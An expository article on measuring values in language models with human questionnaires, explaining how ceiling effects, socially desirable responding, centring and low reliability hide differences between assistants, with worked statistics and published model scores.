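# Ceiling effects and socially desirable answers in value questionnaires given to aligned language models

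## Value questionnaires and how language models answer them

Psychologists use value questionnaires to find out what a person cares about. The respondent rates short statements or descriptions on a fixed scale, and the researcher averages the ratings into scores for values such as benevolence, power and fairness. Since at least 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, hoping that the scores would describe the values the models express and predict how they treat their users.

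In the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents rate how much each described person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). One of the four items that measure benevolence begins "It's very important to them to help the people around them". Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave all 40 items to eight openly available models. Two of them, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B, averaged exactly 6.00 over the four benevolence items, so both must have chosen the top answer every time. A third, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 5.62. A researcher therefore can't tell from these four items which of the two Qwen3 models puts more weight on helping people.

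Some models score below the top of the scale. On benevolence, four of the eight averaged between 4.00 and 5.00, and the small Qwen2.5-7B averaged 2.12. How often scores bunch together, and how to interpret a score of 2.12, depends on how the questionnaires work.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed this questionnaire to measure the values in his theory. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats values as goals that people need to cope with bodily needs, other people, and the survival of their group. He arranges ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while pursuing a value conflicts with pursuing those opposite it.

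| Group | Values, with the goal each expresses | Opposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power (control over people and resources); achievement (success by social standards) | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge); hedonism (pleasure) | Conservation |
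| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint towards others and their norms); tradition (respect for inherited customs) | Openness to change |

Hedonism lies on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. The oppositions between values matter for reading a profile, because the theory predicts that someone who rates power highly will tend to rate benevolence lower.

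Three versions are in common use. The European Social Survey has used the 21-item version since its first round, with two items per value, except for universalism, which has three. The 40-item version has three to six items per value. The revised 57-item version uses one sentence per item instead of two and splits the circle into 19 narrower values, which researchers can merge back into the original ten. The longer versions are more reliable. Schwartz reports an average alpha (a measure of how well the items for one value agree, with a maximum of 1) of .57 for 21 items, .64 for 40 and .77 for 57. *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes* (2025) introduces a 20-item replacement for the survey's version, with shorter, gender-neutral wording.

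An item for power in the 40-item version starts "It is important to them to be rich." Neither this item nor the one about helping mentions a workplace, a family or any other setting, since Schwartz wants priorities that hold across situations. Of the six answers, the bottom two deny a likeness and the other four affirm one, from "A little like me" up to "Very much like me". Schwartz put more steps on the positive side because people in pretests used it more often, and the extra steps help separate them. The scale therefore has some protection against answers crowding at the top, but Schwartz based that protection on how people answer.

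Published ratings can be coded in opposite directions, which makes them easy to misread when comparing studies. In the original 21-item coding, 1 means "Very much like me", according to documentation from GESIS, a German social-science institute, which recommends reversing the ratings before scoring. Studies of language models generally report ratings that are already reversed, so 6 means "Very much like me".

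### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgments rest on a handful of intuitive concerns, called foundations. The first version of its questionnaire covers five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, rated from 0 to 5. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) describes its two halves. In one, respondents rate how much a consideration matters when they judge right and wrong, such as whether somebody is in emotional pain. In the other, they rate their agreement with a moral statement, such as that compassion for those who suffer is important. Both examples belong to the care foundation.

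Critics found that the first version suited Western, educated samples better than others and that its fairness items combined two separate ideas. A second version, from 2023, has 36 new items and six foundations, because its developers split fairness into equality (everyone should have the same) and proportionality (people should get what their efforts earn). Raw scores from the two versions are not interchangeable, because the second uses a scale from 1 to 5, which has one step fewer than the first and a midpoint of 3 instead of 2.5.

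The questionnaire does distinguish between human respondents. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, cite the standard finding that US liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives give all five foundations roughly equal weight. If every assistant rates care near the top, any differences between them would have to appear in loyalty, authority and purity.

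### From a rating to a profile

"Like me" is a strange phrase to use in a question to a language model. In their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) address this by treating a score as a summary of systematic patterns in the model's output, without claiming that a mental state lies behind them. On that reading, a value profile is the set of scores one model receives on all the values or foundations in one questionnaire.

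Studies differ in how they get ratings from a model. Song and colleagues sent the model one description at a time with the six possible answers listed below it, and told it to reply with one of those answers and nothing else. They set the temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero. Because models are sensitive to the order of options, they presented each item twice, once with the answers running from high to low and once from low to high, and averaged the two ratings.

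Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, instead put all 57 items of the revised version into one prompt. They ran each model 300 times per prompt type at each of two temperatures, half with male and half with female wording. Because the model sees every item at once, it can fit its later answers to its earlier ones. This was useful to Rozen and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the answers within one conversation are consistent with each other in the way one person's are, but it may be a problem for comparing models.

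Abdulhai and colleagues tested GPT-3 and PaLM, which predate the present generation of assistants. They presented each moral foundations item 50 times, each time in a fresh prompt, and kept the most frequent answer. This method discards information about how the answers varied. If a model answers 4 in 26 runs and 5 in the other 24, the recorded score is 4, whereas the average would be 4.48.

After this the arithmetic is simple. Let $\bar{x}_i$ be the model's rating of item $i$, averaged over option orders and repeats. If $n_v$ items measure value $v$, the raw score for that value is

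$$s_v = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i \in v} \bar{x}_i .$$

For Schwartz's values, researchers usually go one step further and centre the scores. They take the respondent's mean $m$ over all $N$ value items and subtract it from each value score:

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{x}_i , \qquad c_v = s_v - m .$$

Centring the scores leaves only relative priorities. It is used with people because some respondents rate everything highly and others rarely give high ratings. *Compute personal values from PVQ-21/ESS21 data*, the documentation of a scoring program, recommends centring to correct for such response styles, and Rozen and colleagues do the same with models.

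Song and colleagues' published scores show how much difference centring can make. The table covers three of their models. The overall means and centred scores were calculated from the published, rounded figures, with each value weighted by its number of items.

| Model | Mean over 40 items | Benevolence, raw → centred | Universalism, raw → centred | Power, raw → centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4.20 | 6.00 → +1.80 | 5.58 → +1.38 | 1.00 → −3.20 |
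| Qwen3-30B | 5.31 | 6.00 → +0.69 | 5.25 → −0.06 | 3.17 → −2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.75 | 2.12 → +0.37 | 2.67 → +0.92 | 1.00 → −0.75 |

The two Qwen3 models have the same raw benevolence score but different centred scores, because Qwen3-30B gave high ratings to nearly everything. Qwen2.5-7B's raw benevolence score of 2.12 mostly reflects its low ratings overall. It rated benevolence above its own average, and centring narrows its gap with Qwen3-30B from 3.88 to 0.32.

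Centring does not recover the information lost to the ceiling. Both Qwen3 models gave the benevolence items the top rating, so the new gap between them comes entirely from their ratings of other values. Centred scores also have a ceiling of their own, $6 - m$, which means Qwen3-30B could not have scored above +0.69 on any value. Centring leaves the order of values within one model unchanged, so it makes no difference to studies that compare only rankings. It also assumes that the respondent's mean is a matter of style. This seems likely enough for a model that gives low ratings to everything, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

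### Base models, post-training and assistants

Developers make an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of books, articles and web pages. A model that has gone through only this stage is usually called a base model, the term Ye and colleagues use. A base model continues text, so when given a questionnaire item, it may produce a rating or another questionnaire item. Post-training then adapts the base model to follow instructions and fit human preferences, using example answers and feedback on the model's own output. The result is the assistant that the public uses, and most questionnaire studies test assistants.

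Post-training can plausibly change a model's ratings on a value questionnaire even if it includes no such questionnaires, because the same parameters produce both a reply to a worried user and a choice among six response options. Training that makes kind and careful replies more probable will tend to make text by a kind and careful speaker more probable in general, and "Very much like me", after a description of somebody who helps others, is text of that sort. Assistants also learn to describe themselves, commonly as helpful, and an item about helping resembles a request for that description, especially since models can often identify from the wording which value an item measures. Ratings should therefore be higher for benevolence and lower for power. The effect on tradition and stimulation is much harder to predict, because the training does not obviously push either rating up or down.

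Abdulhai and colleagues made an early observation that loosely fits this. They found that DaVinci3, a version of GPT-3 that they believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was further from human averages on the moral foundations than DaVinci2. But the two models can differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

The direction of the scores proves little on its own. Rozen and colleagues point out that people in many societies also rank care for those close to them high and dominance low. A model could learn that order from human text alone. Further explanation would be needed if assistants resembled each other more closely than people do, or scored nearer to the ends of the scale.

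### Alike across models, or flat within one

"Uniform" can mean that profiles are almost the same across models (near-uniform) or that one model scores all the values alike (flat). If ten assistants all returned Qwen3-235B's raw profile, with 6.00 on benevolence and 1.00 on power, their profiles would be perfectly uniform across models, but none would be flat. If one model rated every item 2 and another rated every item 5, both profiles would be flat, but their raw scores would differ by three points on every value. Centring would turn both into a row of zeros and make the two models look identical. A report that several models have "uniform values" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it compares models or values, and whether the scores are raw or centred.

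Near-uniform profiles can have several causes, including ceiling effects and socially desirable responding. A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch at the top of a scale, so the scale can't measure real differences beyond that point. Researchers call the same bunching at the bottom a floor effect, and the two scores of 1.00 for power in the table above may be examples. Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that looks good by common norms, whether or not it describes how the respondent otherwise behaves.

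Ceiling effects and socially desirable answers can each occur without the other. An assistant that helps everyone who writes to it and rates itself 6 for helping has given an accurate answer at the ceiling. A general tendency to agree can also produce scores at the ceiling. Qwen3-30B scored 6.00 on benevolence, but also on achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. A model that only chose answers that look good would have little reason to claim that it seeks every chance to have fun, so indiscriminate agreement seems the better explanation, though the scores are not enough to establish this.

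A model can also give socially desirable answers without reaching the top of the scale. For example, a model whose conduct would merit a 3 on some value might report 4.5, with plenty of room left above it. If every model inflated its score by the same 1.5 points without reaching the top, the differences between them would not change. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reports large desirability effects in nine models under ordinary rating scales, and cautions that such responding may obscure differences between models when it comes from safety training. It measures how far an instruction shifts a model's scores in the desirable direction, so a model can show a large effect even if all its scores are near the middle of the scale.

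## How a ceiling hides differences between models

Inflating every model's score by the same amount preserves the differences between models only until the scores reach the top of the scale.

### Scores above the top of the scale

Suppose two assistants would score 6.2 and 7.4 for benevolence on a scale with no upper limit. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, where the highest score is 6, both score 6. The 1.2-point difference is lost, and the data look the same as if both would score exactly 6 on the unlimited scale.

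Statisticians call this censoring. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, write the rule like this, with $y^*$ for the true score, $y$ for the recorded one, and $a$ and $b$ for the bottom and top of the scale:

$$y = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } y^* \le a \\ y^* & \text{if } a < y^* < b \\ b & \text{if } y^* \ge b \end{cases}$$

Censoring differs from truncation, in which the researcher discards the values above the limit, according to *Robustness of statistical methods*. Someone may notice that a truncated data set is smaller than it should be, but a censored one looks complete because every model has a score.

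A ceiling can distort the spread of a group of scores more than the mean or median. If five imaginary assistants have true scores of 5.2, 5.8, 6.2, 6.9 and 7.4 on a scale that stops at 6, the last three are all recorded as 6. The mean falls from 6.3 to 5.8 and the median only from 6.2 to 6.0, but the standard deviation drops from 0.87 to 0.35. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* reports the same pattern for simulated test scores capped at 33. The mean was too low, the median was less affected, and the variance was badly biased. This is a problem for anyone comparing models, because they need the variance to see how much the models differ.

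On a real item, the ceiling starts to hide differences between models a little below 6, because each model has to pick one of six answers. If a model's inclination is 5.6, the nearest answer is 6.

Researchers can sometimes recover part of what a ceiling hides. Tobit regression treats a top score as "the maximum or higher" and estimates what lies above the limit from the scores below it and an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The correction can be large. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of 4,059 mood ratings taken after class were at the maximum of 7. The coefficient linking mood before class to mood afterwards was 0.28 in an ordinary model and 0.63 in a Tobit model.

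That method needs a good number of scores below the ceiling. If every assistant scores 6 on benevolence, a higher assumed mean always fits the data better than a lower one, so the method can't produce an estimate. It also assumes that true values can exceed the ceiling. Wang and Li distinguish censored scores from scores at the end of a scale that are true values, such as zero for a person who drinks no alcohol. An assistant's 6 might also be a true value. Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone and would need other evidence, such as whether assistants that all score 6 behave differently when helping one person disadvantages another.

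### Small differences and ordinary noise

Differences can also become unreadable without reaching the ceiling, if they shrink below the noise. A model's rating shifts with the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and, above temperature zero, chance. Psychologists use reliability to judge whether a measure can tell respondents apart despite such noise. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, describe it as the extent to which a measure ranks individuals consistently. In its simplest form, which also appears in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, it is a ratio of variances. For models it becomes

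$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of true scores between models and $\sigma_E$ that of the error.

For illustration, suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, reliability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.80. If post-training has reduced the standard deviation of the true scores to 0.1, reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.10. The questionnaire is as precise as before, but nine tenths of the variance in the scores is now noise, and a new set of prompts would largely reshuffle the ranking.

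Hedge and colleagues stress that an effect can replicate very well and still be poor at ranking people. One of their examples is the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word's letters when the word spells another colour. Every attempt in one large replication project reproduced it. An effect replicates that well when almost everyone shows it to a similar degree, which leaves only small differences to rank people by. The finding that assistants rate benevolence above power may be of this kind. It could hold in every study and still be of little use for telling assistants apart.

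*Clarifying the reliability paradox* explains that low reliability affects comparisons between groups as well as rankings and correlations. In the illustration with a reliability of 0.10, if open and proprietary models differ by 0.8 standard deviations of the true scores, they differ by only $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.10}$, or about 0.25, standard deviations of the recorded scores.

Averaging $k$ runs with independent errors divides the error variance by $k$, so 36 runs would bring the reliability of 0.10 back up to 0.80. The prompt would have to vary between runs, since repeating one prompt only averages out sampling randomness. But more runs can't separate the two assistants at 6.2 and 7.4 if both answer 6 every time.

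In that case the error variance and the variance between models are both zero, so the reliability is zero divided by zero. Rozen and colleagues had a related problem when they correlated values with each other. Some values had no variance for Gemma 2 27B at temperature zero, so they could not calculate the correlations. A model that repeats its answers perfectly may therefore look like an ideal respondent but add nothing to a comparison.

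### Weak correlations with behaviour

Researchers test whether value scores predict behaviour by correlating the scores with a measure of behaviour across models. This correlation tends to weaken when the scores vary little.

The problem is familiar from university admissions. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, use the example of the Graduate Record Examination, a US entrance test. A university can check whether the test predicts performance only among students it admitted, and those students have higher and more similar scores than the applicants did. Let $r$ be the correlation in the full population and $u$ the standard deviation of the restricted group divided by that of the full one. The correlation in the restricted group is then

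$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}} .$$

If $r = 0.6$ and $u = 0.3$, for example, $r'$ is about 0.22. The questionnaire would seem to barely predict behaviour, even though the underlying relationship had not changed. *Direct Selection* gives a real example of 668 people who took two US college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores correlated at .66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, where $u$ was about 0.51, the correlation was .43, close to the .41 that the formula gives.

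Using the formula in reverse to correct a weak correlation between value scores and behaviour calls for caution. The correction needs the standard deviation of an unrestricted population, and assistants have no obvious counterpart to the pool of applicants. The result also depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. If the observed correlation is 0.22, a $u$ of 0.3 gives a corrected value of 0.60, while a $u$ of 0.6 gives 0.35. Hunter and colleagues also distinguish direct restriction, where people are selected on the test itself, from indirect restriction, where they are selected on something related to it. They show that the direct formula corrects too little in indirect cases. The indirect case seems closer to that of assistants, because developers don't select them by their questionnaire scores.

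A ceiling is a different problem, and the formula errs in the opposite direction. Admitted students still have accurate test scores, whereas a model at the ceiling has a score that is too low. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) lists the assumptions behind the direct correction, which are a linear relationship and equal scatter around the line at every score. It adds that corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail. But a ceiling breaks both assumptions systematically, because models with quite different conduct all score 6.

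A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of the error. Suppose true scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.6 with behaviour, and the top half of the models are recorded at the ceiling. The recorded scores then correlate with behaviour at about 0.51, and $u$ is about 0.58. Applying the direct correction would give 0.72, well above the true 0.6. With nine models in ten at the ceiling, the recorded correlation would be about 0.31.

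So the sharp fall to 0.22 applies when the assistants' inclinations really have become more alike. A ceiling alone lowers the correlation less for the same loss of spread. Both may be present at once, along with noise. A weak correlation across models whose scores barely vary is therefore poor evidence that the questionnaire fails to predict behaviour, though it is no evidence that the questionnaire succeeds.

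### Items that are too easy to endorse

Item response theory, a family of statistical models for questionnaires and tests, describes the same loss one item at a time. Take an item with two answers, yes and no. The respondent has a trait level $\theta$, and the item has a threshold $b$, the level at which yes and no are equally likely. A discrimination parameter $a$ sets how steeply the probability of a yes rises around the threshold:

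$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}} .$$

An item is informative where a small change in the trait makes a large change in the answer. *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* connects information to the squared slope of this curve. The slope is $aP(1-P)$. Squaring it and dividing by the variance of a yes-or-no answer, $P(1-P)$, gives

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P).$$

The table shows what happens to an imaginary item with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$.

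| Trait level | Probability of a yes | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

At level 3 it takes about 14 such items to yield as much information as one item yields at level 1. Adding more items of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to separate assistants that already say yes to nearly all of them. An item with a threshold near 3 would separate them much better. *Selecting optimal screening items for delirium* applies this idea in medicine, choosing items according to the severity at which doctors need to tell patients apart.

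Six answer options are better than two. *Measuring mind wandering with experience sampling during task performance* gives a sense of how much better: when its authors collapsed five-point ratings into two categories, the test lost about 60% of its information. A rating scale has several thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring answers, and so stays informative over a wider range. But a model well past the last threshold, between 5 and 6, is past all the others too. For that model the six-point item is about as uninformative as the yes-or-no one. (Related item response models exist for forced choice, where the respondent compares two statements.)

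### Why centring is no cure

When two models' raw scores for a value are both at the ceiling, any gap between their centred scores comes entirely from their ratings of other values, as the two Qwen3 models showed. The gap can even be in the opposite direction from the real difference between the models.

Suppose two models both score 6 on benevolence, the top of the scale, and have overall means of 4.5 and 4.0, so their centred scores are 1.5 and 2.0. On an unbounded scale, the first model would score 7.4 on benevolence and the second 6.2. Benevolence accounts for four of the 40 items, so without the ceiling the overall means would be 4.64 and 4.02, assuming no other value is cut off. The centred scores would then be 2.76 and 2.18. The ceiling has reversed the ranking, and a reader can't detect this from the scores of 1.5 and 2.0 alone.

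Researchers comparing two models can at least publish the raw scores next to the centred ones, so that readers can see when both are at the ceiling.

### The profile that nearly everyone shares

Another common way to compare models is to correlate their whole profiles, value by value. Two profiles can correlate at 0.9 even when the models share only what models in general have in common, so a correlation this high is not by itself strong evidence that two models have the same values.

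Much of the agreement between models can come from the ranking of values that people in most societies share, with benevolence high and power low. Rozen and colleagues compared models with a human ranking drawn from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and found rank correlations above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, but a very low correlation for GPT-4 with the plain questionnaire instructions. Two models that both follow the human ranking will also tend to agree with each other, just as two randomly chosen countries would.

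The size of this effect is easy to work out. Treat each profile as a shared average profile plus the model's own deviations from it. As an illustration, let the shared profile have a standard deviation of 1.2 across values and each model's deviations one of 0.4, with the deviations unrelated to the shared profile. If the two models' deviations are also unrelated to each other, their profiles correlate at

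$$\frac{1.2^2}{1.2^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.90 .$$

If the deviations are exact opposites, so that each model is high wherever the other is low, the correlation is still 0.80.

Researchers should therefore subtract the shared profile first and correlate what remains. In the illustration, this gives a correlation of 0 for the unrelated deviations and −1 for the opposite ones. Centring can't replace this step, because it subtracts the same number from all of a model's scores rather than a different number for each value, and so leaves the correlation between two profiles unchanged.

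The correlation between models' profiles depends on which average is subtracted from them. Subtracting the human average shows how models differ from people, but if post-training shifts all assistants in the same direction, their remaining profiles will still correlate. Subtracting the models' own average removes that shared shift and leaves only the differences between them, but this works poorly with few models. With two, each deviates from their joint average by the same amount in opposite directions, so the correlation is −1 whatever their values are. With ten models that have nothing further in common, the typical correlation is still slightly negative, at about −0.11.

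A model's remaining deviations after the subtraction may also be mostly noise, so they are worth interpreting only if a different set of prompts produces similar ones.

### Checking for a ceiling

The simplest check for a ceiling is to count the answers in the end category, separately for each model and value, before averaging anything, because averages can hide them. In the results of Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B's benevolence score of 5.62 is the average of eight ratings, from four items in two option orders. An average that high requires at least five of the eight ratings to be 6, the top of the scale. There is no agreed share of end-category answers at which a ceiling becomes serious, but in the dance classes, 28.8% was enough to make the ordinary coefficient less than half the Tobit estimate.

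A large share of top answers suggests a ceiling, but whether the models can still be told apart is a separate matter. To find out, the researcher has to compare the spread between models with the noise from prompts and repeats. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, did something similar for 60 tests of language models, mostly tests of ability, and judged nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the best models could no longer be reliably distinguished. For each test they took the gap between the first and fifth best scores and divided it by the standard error of that gap:

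$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta} .$$

$R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores divided by the standard error of that gap. At the usual 95% level, an $R$ of 1.96 or less counts as no reliable difference. If five assistants have benevolence scores ranging from 5.6 to 5.9, each with a standard error of 0.15 across prompts, the standard error of the gap is about 0.21. $R$ is then 1.4, so the ranking means little. The cutoff is also generous, because picking out the two extremes inflates $R$. Among five models that did not differ at all, $R$ would still average about 1.6.

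The formula Akhtar and colleagues use for the standard error of accuracy scores doesn't fit ratings, so for questionnaires the standard error has to come from repeated runs with different prompts. Many evaluations skip this step. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

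Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated only when the top models are indistinguishable and score close to the highest score observed. If the models are indistinguishable but score lower, they call it stagnation. This distinction is also useful for value scores. If all assistants score about 3.5 on tradition, with hardly any answers at either end of the scale, there is no ceiling. The models may really be alike, or the items may not be sensitive enough to tell them apart, and a longer scale would probably not help.

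The last check is whether the models keep their order when the prompt changes. The researcher ranks them on one value under two or more wordings and calculates the rank correlation, which directly measures reliability in Hedge and colleagues' sense. Tied models should share a rank. If six of ten assistants score exactly 6.00 and the ranking separates them by their position in the spreadsheet, their order will look perfectly stable only because the spreadsheet order stayed the same. A stable order among untied models is better evidence of real differences, but it can also come from a consistent tendency to agree with everything, as Qwen3-30B seems to have. The ranking is therefore worth repeating with centred scores for values that aren't near the ceiling.

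## How similar assistants' value and moral profiles are

Checking for a ceiling requires raw scores for each value from a fair number of models. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) published such scores for the first version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They mainly studied how a model's answers change when it plays a character, but they also gave the 30 items, with no character assigned, to 15 assistants from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each prompt contained one item, and the model had to begin its reply with a rating from 0 to 5. The researchers repeated every item ten times.

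### Care and fairness

The table covers 14 of the 15 assistants, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.5. The means and standard deviations were calculated from the published scores.

| Foundation | Mean | Lowest score | Highest score | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.51 | 3.83 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 4.97 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.36 |
| Care | 4.27 | 3.50 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 5.00 (GPT-4o Mini) | 0.37 |
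| Authority | 2.59 | 1.60 (GPT-4.1) | 3.20 (DeepSeek V3) | 0.45 |
| Loyalty | 2.57 | 1.42 (GPT-4.1) | 3.65 (GPT-4.1 Nano) | 0.62 |
| Purity | 1.91 | 0.83 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) | 3.52 (GPT-4.1 Nano) | 0.81 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority, 3.00 on fairness and 2.50 on purity. These round scores could reflect its real profile, but they could also result from usable ratings on only a few items. Including them would raise the standard deviation for care from 0.37 to 0.68, so whether the models look alike can depend on one model's unusual scores.

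The standard errors printed next to the scores suggest that an average of 4.27 or 4.51 leaves less room below the maximum of 5 than it seems to. Costa and colleagues describe these errors as computed across repeated runs, but some are too large for that. Llama 4 Scout's care score is 4.12 with an error of 0.82, and ten runs averaging 4.12 on this scale can't produce an error above about 0.64. The errors fit the variation among the six items of a foundation, with each item averaged over its repeats.

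If that is what they are, they reveal how many items reached the maximum. Let $d_i$ be the distance of item $i$'s average from 5, and $\bar{d}$ the mean of the six distances, which is also the distance of the foundation score from 5. The standard error is then given by

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(d_i - \bar{d})^2 .$$

It equals $\bar{d}$ exactly when $\sum d_i^2 = (\sum d_i)^2$. No item can score above 5, so no distance is negative, and the equation holds only if at most one item scores below 5.

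Eight of the 28 care and fairness scores behind the table meet this condition to two decimal places. DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash meet it on both foundations, and Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout meet it on fairness. GPT-4o Mini scored at the ceiling on care, at 5.00 with zero error. Gemini 2.5 Flash's care score of 4.35 is below the ceiling because of a single item, which it rated at about 1.1 while rating the other five at about 5. The two DeepSeek models rated their one lower care item at about 2.4 and 2.0. If all three models gave the same item their low rating, their order on the care scale reflects how they rated that one item.

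Other models stay below the maximum. Claude Haiku 4.5's fairness score of 3.83, with an error of 0.17, is consistent with five ratings of 4 and one of 3. GPT-4.1 Nano's fairness ratings were also very close to 4. On the half of the questionnaire that asks about relevance, 4 means "very relevant" and 5 means "extremely relevant". The scores don't show whether a model that always picks the milder phrase gives fairness less weight or just avoids extreme answers.

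Chance explains little of the spread between models. DeepSeek V3, the least consistent model when playing characters, varied by about 0.31 points per rating from one repeat to the next. A foundation score averages 60 ratings, so at that rate its sampling error would be about 0.04 points, far below the 0.36 that separates models on fairness. Repeating the same questions would barely change the models' order, but rewording them might, and the no-character scores come from a single wording.

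Assistants with similar average ratings also differ greatly in how steady their ratings are, which a table of averages doesn't show. When both played characters, DeepSeek V3's ratings varied about 33 times as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Differences between developers accounted for 96% of the variation in steadiness (on a logarithmic scale).

### Loyalty, authority and purity

The models differ more on the other three foundations, but comparing whole profiles can hide this. The profiles of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 correlate at 0.99 across the five foundations. The two models are within about 0.3 points of each other on care and fairness, but DeepSeek V3 scores 1.53 points higher on loyalty, 1.60 higher on authority and 1.57 higher on purity, on a scale that spans five points. The correlation is high because both models score well above the rest on care and fairness, and it doesn't measure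 the size of that gap.

Models from the same developer can differ widely. OpenAI's five models cover the table's full range of loyalty scores, from 1.42 for GPT-4.1 to 3.65 for GPT-4.1 Nano, a smaller model of the same generation. Nano's profile is almost flat, with every foundation between 3.13 and 3.95. That resembles the profile of US conservatives, but a small model could just as well produce it by answering 3 or 4 to everything, similar to the indiscriminate agreement that seemed likely for Qwen3-30B.

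Purity scores have a problem at the bottom of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.83 with an error of 0.54. If it gave each item the same whole-number rating every time, the only six ratings that fit those figures are a 3, a 2 and four zeros. The four items rated zero would then be unable to distinguish it from a model that rejected purity more firmly. GPT-4.1 scored nearly as low, at 0.98, but its ratings varied less, with an error of 0.26.

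Assistants' default answers crowd near the top of the scale, but this does not mean that they cannot use the rest of it. When Costa and colleagues had each model answer as 100 different characters, one character raised the average authority score across models from 2.55 to 4.58 and the average purity score from 1.95 to 4.40. Another lowered the average care score from 4.11 to 2.91.

Ratings varied less across characters for care and fairness than for the other three foundations. Costa and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, across characters, of each item's average rating. Averaged over the 15 models, it was 0.63 for care, 0.55 for fairness and about 0.91 for the other three foundations together. One likely reason is that most of the characters are people who would plausibly value care and fairness. Another is that ratings that start near 5 have little room to rise.

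Profiles can also vary with the language of the questionnaire. Aksoy gave the 36-item second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The profiles differed considerably between languages, and some models adapted to the language more than others. These models are older, but the finding suggests that a profile measured in English may not hold in other languages. Two assistants with very similar profiles in English might therefore differ in Farsi.

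### Judging particular wrongs

The best evidence for real differences comes from another instrument. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 vignettes, each a short description of somebody doing something questionable. In one, meant to show a violation of loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The models rated how wrong each behaviour was, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative US sample from 2015.

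Questionnaire respondents say whether a principle matters, and hardly anyone has a reason to say that compassion doesn't, whereas vignette respondents judge how serious one act is. A respondent who values compassion can still think that laughing at a forgetful actor in a school play is only somewhat wrong. Because the acts vary in seriousness, their ratings should spread out more over the scale. The vignettes also cover liberty, which the questionnaire's first version lacks, and include breaches of social convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, for comparison.

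Kirgis found that the models ordered the moral foundations roughly as people do. On average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity) less severely. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. Models from the same provider tended to cluster together in a plot of the two main dimensions along which the ratings varied. The first dimension mostly reflected loyalty, and the second separated models that stress sanctity from those that stress fairness and liberty.

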